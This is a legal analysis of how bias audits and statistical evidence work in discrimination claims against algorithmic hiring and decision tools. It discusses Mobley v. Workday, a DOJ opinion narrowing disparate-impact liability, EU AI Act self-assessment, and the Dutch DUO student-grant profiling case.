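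In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. According to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, the court found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a common policy of using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday can ask the court to reconsider once both sides have exchanged evidence. If the system's effects vary as much between employers as those of pymetrics did, Workday will have a serious argument that the applicants' situations are too different for a collective action.

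Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but neither covers California. The judge rejected the argument on 6 March 2026. In the same order, the judge dismissed a disability claim by an applicant with asthma and a history of cancer. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the complaint had not alleged that the software could detect those conditions.

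The applicant then explained her claim by alleging that hiring algorithms can detect medical leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, and use them as proxies for illness. The judge let this claim proceed on 22 June, but Workday had disputed only whether she could add the new allegations, not whether they were sufficient. A test showing that a tool deducts points for employment gaps would be evidence for such an allegation.

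The June ruling also let applicants who live outside California pursue claims under California law. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers at the firm Duane Morris, explain that the applicants allege Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. The judge added that under California law an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable. She dismissed an Asian American applicant's race claim without considering its merits, because the applicant had added it without permission. None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

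### Obtaining the records

Once a case survives dismissal, each side can demand relevant records from the other. The *Mobley* claimants wanted the data for an outcome analysis, but on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused two of their main requests.

The court ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data. A party has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control", and according to CDF Labor Law (2026), Workday's standard contract makes customers the owners of their content. The claimants can still seek records from the employers, but would have to pursue many companies separately. If only a few comply, an expert will have little basis for conclusions about the other employers.

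The judge also let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. The claimants had argued that any privilege covered only communications about the data, not the underlying facts, according to an earlier order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Workday still had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, according to PYMNTS.

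Being denied the applicant data probably hurts the claimants more, because their expert could use the raw records to run a new outcome analysis without seeing anything Workday's lawyers had prepared.

### Why companies test in private or not at all

Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool tests it and finds an impact ratio of 0.67 for women. If the result isn't privileged, a claimant can use it to prove the disparity. She can also argue that the vendor knew about the problem and kept selling the tool. A vendor that never tested its tool would have no such result to disclose, but it would also have no test results to defend the tool with.

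Having lawyers direct the test limits how a company can use a good result, because it generally can't cite the favourable part of a privileged analysis in court and keep the rest secret. The company may therefore test privately first, fix what it can, and then commission a second audit for publication. Applicants benefit if the company fixes the tool, but published audits will show better results than the private tests of tools that companies left unchanged.

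Lending law handles voluntary self-testing better than Title VII, which has no equivalent protection. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can keep the results of a voluntary self-test confidential if it takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending in matched testers, but not analyses of existing loan files. Claimants can still demand the records of real decisions, but not the protected test results.

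Correcting a disparity can also create legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose a disparate-impact case. But the Court also accepted that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before giving it. An employer is therefore safer changing a hiring tool before it scores any applicants than discarding the scores afterwards.

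### Expert testimony, proof and remedy

A published audit report is a statement made out of court, so the party relying on it usually needs a witness who can explain the analysis and answer questions about it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering expert testimony in federal court has to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Judges may also consider the method's known error rate and whether other researchers have reviewed or accepted the method.

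An expert who tested the vendor's demonstration account would have trouble showing that her results apply to an employer with a different cut-off. An expert who compared many groups should expect questions about false positives. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), a trial judge excluded an expert's analysis of layoffs among several groups of older workers, partly because he had not corrected for multiple comparisons. A federal appeals court overturned the exclusion and held that the judge's standard of reliability was too strict. The missing correction could still make the analysis less persuasive to a jury.

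At trial, the claimant generally has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities, which is a different standard from a 5% significance level. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no real difference, so a p-value of 0.04 doesn't mean that discrimination is 96% likely. A jury can weigh the statistics alongside emails, design records and witness testimony.

If the plaintiff wins, the same data can help measure the loss. At the men's rate, the hiring tool would have recommended 300 women instead of 200. The data don't show which of the 800 rejected women should have advanced, and not everyone who is recommended gets hired. If the employer hired one in ten of the people recommended, the shortfall of 100 recommendations would correspond to about ten jobs. A court could divide the lost pay from those jobs among the women affected.

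Title VII allows back pay and orders to change the practice in disparate-impact cases, but reserves compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination. Even in intentional-discrimination cases, if an applicant proves only that sex was a motivating factor, the employer avoids damages by showing it would have made the same decision anyway. Rerunning her application with a man's name could help show this. If her score rises from 58 to 59 and the cut-off is 70, the name affected the score but did not cause the rejection.

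### Why a passed audit is not a defence

Title VII gives no immunity to an employer whose tool has passed an audit. The audit may have covered a different job, a different version of the tool, or a different issue from the one the claimant raises. For example, an assurance opinion that a vendor calculated its ratios correctly doesn't establish that the scores measure anything the job requires.

An employer can't answer a discrimination claim about its screening software just by showing that its final hires are balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and about 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then chose from those who had passed, promoting 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white ones. The Supreme Court still allowed Black employees who had failed the exam to sue, because Title VII protects individuals and the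 exam had denied them the chance to be promoted.

California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, take the most sensible approach to audits. They make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence. The factors include the quality, scope and recency of the testing, its results, and how the employer responded. A careful audit can therefore help an employer, while an old or superficial one may not. An employer that ignored a bad result may be worse off than if it had not tested. Employers must also keep the data from these systems for four years, which claimants can then analyse.

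### The Justice Department's opinion

On 9 June 2026, Justice Department lawyers told the EEOC that its interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) starts from the rule that government may not discriminate by race or pressure others to do so. The Office argues that because almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, an employer that could be liable for the resulting gap has a reason to make decisions by race until the gap disappears. It cites New Haven's discarded exam as an example, and a 2015 housing case in which the Supreme Court warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions".

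The Office doesn't conclude that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are invalid. It reads them narrowly instead, as a way of exposing practices that are likely to involve intentional discrimination. It draws on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court interpreted part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Each step of a disparate-impact case would become harder for the claimant:

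| Step | What the Office would require |
|---|---|
| **Disparity** | The claimant must show that the particular practice caused it, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices. Her complaint must already contain facts that make this plausible. |
| **Justification** | The practice need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are presumed to be job-related. |
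| **Alternative** | The claimant must prove that another practice would reduce the disparity and work equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, she loses. |

The Office also calls the Uniform Guidelines' validation rules unlawful. These rules tell an employer whose test has an adverse impact how to document that the test is job-related. The Office counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study of whether scores predict performance.

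The concern about employers adjusting decisions by race is real, as *Ricci* shows, but the proposed standard for justification is much harder to defend. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job-related, and a presumption in the employer's favour largely removes that burden. The Office presumes that procedures including aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, but *Griggs* rejected a general intelligence test and a high-school requirement. The Office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court held that the lack of intent did not make the requirements lawful.

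### The critics' reply and the state of the law

A group of former EEOC leaders, including Burrows and another former chair, Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their arguments. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that covers more than intentional discrimination. They say the Office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci* and ignores how the majority reconciled the two kinds of claim. They also argue that *Callais*, a case about electoral districts, is a poor guide to employment law, and that the Office offers no evidence that the established rules push employers to make decisions based on race. They warn that the Office's standard would let employers use untested AI screening tools.

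The critics have the better reading of the current statute and precedents. The constitutional question is more open, because the majority in *Ricci* expressly left it undecided, and the Supreme Court could still adopt the Office's view.

For now, the opinion doesn't bind the courts or change Title VII, as Husch Blackwell stresses, and private claimants can still sue. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) cautions that the opinion isn't permission to stop monitoring hiring tools statistically. Its main effect is on federal enforcement, which was already declining. The EEOC supported Mobley early in his case, but according to the National Law Review it had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims before the opinion came out. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has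 also given them up.

Federal agencies are withdrawing the guidelines one at a time. The federal personnel office removed its references to them, and the Labor Department then published a rule on 21 August rescinding the federal contractor regulations that contained them. The rule takes effect on 26 October, according to HR Daily Advisor. The EEOC has not yet withdrawn the guidelines, since the latest reported step there is a proposal under White House review.

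The EEOC also proposes to end the annual report on workers' race, ethnicity and sex, a change that could matter more to auditors. Seyfarth calls the report the federal government's most comprehensive source of demographic information about workforces. According to Littler, Colorado has passed a law to keep such reporting even if the federal requirement ends. Workforce figures can't replace applicant records, but they can help identify employers that deserve a closer look.

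State law can also provide a route to court when federal agencies won't act. California has its own rules, and since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions. An employer in either state that stopped testing because of the federal opinion would be taking a considerable risk.

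### Which tests would gain or lose weight

If the courts adopted the Office's view, the value of each kind of evidence in a Title VII case would shift:

| Evidence | Likely change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched-input test** | More weight | It isolates the tool and bears directly on unequal treatment |
| **Impact ratio for a whole hiring process** | Less weight | It doesn't identify which practice caused the gap |
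| **Separate ratios for each job and stage** | More weight than pooled figures | They help tie the gap to one practice |
| **Validation study** | Less often needed | The employer could usually rely on the presumption |
| **Search for alternative models** | Harder to use | The alternative would have to be equally good and no more costly |
| **Design records and emails** | More weight | They can show what the company knew and intended |

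The Office's standard would weaken claims about proxies most. The hiring tool that penalises employment gaps passes a name test, so the claimant has to rely on the outcome analysis, with its ratio of 0.67. Under that standard, the employer could reply that a continuous work history is plausibly related to the job, without having to show that people with gaps perform worse.

She could then propose a model without the penalty. If its loss of accuracy was within the margin of error, Upstart's monitor would have treated it as comparable to the employer's model, but the Office would probably treat the difference as debatable and side with the employer. An estimate from small models that a better alternative exists would be even less likely to succeed. But if she produced an actual model that was just as accurate and no more expensive, the employer's refusal to use it would become evidence of intent.

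Statistics would still have some value in cases about intent. The Office accepts that they can help prove a "pattern or practice" of intentional discrimination, alongside other evidence. A large disparity combined with a consistent penalty for women's names would be much stronger evidence than either result alone, though a court would still have to decide whose intent the software's behaviour reflects.

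White applicants could also use the matched-input test to support claims. The Office insists that Title VII protects majority and minority groups alike, and most of the newer language models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black-associated names. Vendors that try to reduce disparities could face claims too. The Office regards even neutral-looking changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, which could cover pymetrics' practice of retraining models to meet the four-fifths rule. A vendor would be safer if its records showed that it removed an input because the input did not predict performance.

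The Office's analysis does not cover age claims, because age does not receive the same constitutional protection as race. The age claim in *Mobley*, the claim that other applicants have provisional permission to join, could therefore continue even if the courts accepted the opinion in full. Employers already have an easier defense against age claims, because they can justify a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

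### Self-assessment under the European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires a check before a high-risk system goes on the market, but the company that makes the system, called the provider, usually carries it out. For tools that screen job applicants, score borrowers or assess benefit claims, the provider follows a procedure called *internal control*, which doesn't require an outside auditor to test the system or read its technical documentation. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares the technical documentation with the rules for high-risk systems, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

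Notified bodies, the outside assessors that providers pay, have a much smaller role. Their assessment can be required for certain biometric systems, mainly where the provider has not fully applied official standards, and for AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment under other laws. Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

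Most systems that decide about jobs, loans and benefits therefore need only an internal assessment before sale, not an external audit. After sale, market surveillance authorities can still demand a provider's documentation and data. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can also request the documentation, and can ask for technical testing if the documentation isn't enough to establish whether discrimination occurred. These powers will help only if the authorities use them, and New York City's experience with complaints suggests they might not.

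A declaration of conformity is also no defence to a discrimination claim. Under European equality law, the burden of proof shifts to the employer if the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and an audit can supply those facts. Secrecy can also hurt the employer. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to see the file of the person hired, but that a national court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose anything. A European vendor that withholds its test data may therefore run a risk that Workday avoided by claiming privilege.

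### The Dutch student-grant case

The case of DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, shows how an outcome analysis can lead to repayment without a court first ruling on each person's case. Students living away from home received a larger grant than those living with their parents. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to find students who had given a false address. The profile was based mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, with higher risk scores for vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents. Staff used the scores to help choose whom to investigate, including through home visits.

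The profile did not use ethnicity or names, so a test that varied only names would have found nothing. It was also simple enough that it might fall outside the AI Act, which is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that about 97% of the students in the cases they had collected from lawyers had a migration background. This was a strong warning sign, but it didn't measure whom DUO selected, because students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those investigated. DUO stopped using the profile, and the education ministry hired the accounting firm PwC to investigate.

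DUO kept no record of students' migration background, so it lacked the data for a proper comparison. The national statistics office supplied totals by group, which allowed the nonprofit Algorithm Audit to examine the profile without seeing any individual's origin. The nonprofit analyzed data on more than 250,000 students and found that those with a non-European migration background received high risk scores and were investigated more often than students of Dutch origin.

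PwC's findings, published in March 2024, led the government to acknowledge indirect discrimination (the European counterpart of disparate impact), and the education minister apologised. Living near one's parents is plausibly connected with a false address, and that connection might have been enough under the lenient standard the American Office of Legal Counsel proposes. European law is stricter because it requires the agency to show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

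In November 2024 the Dutch Data Protection Authority also concluded that the method was discriminatory and unlawful. According to the authority, DUO selected about 21,500 students for checks between 2013 and 2022, partly on the basis of the profile. The same month, the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students for fines and reclaimed grants.
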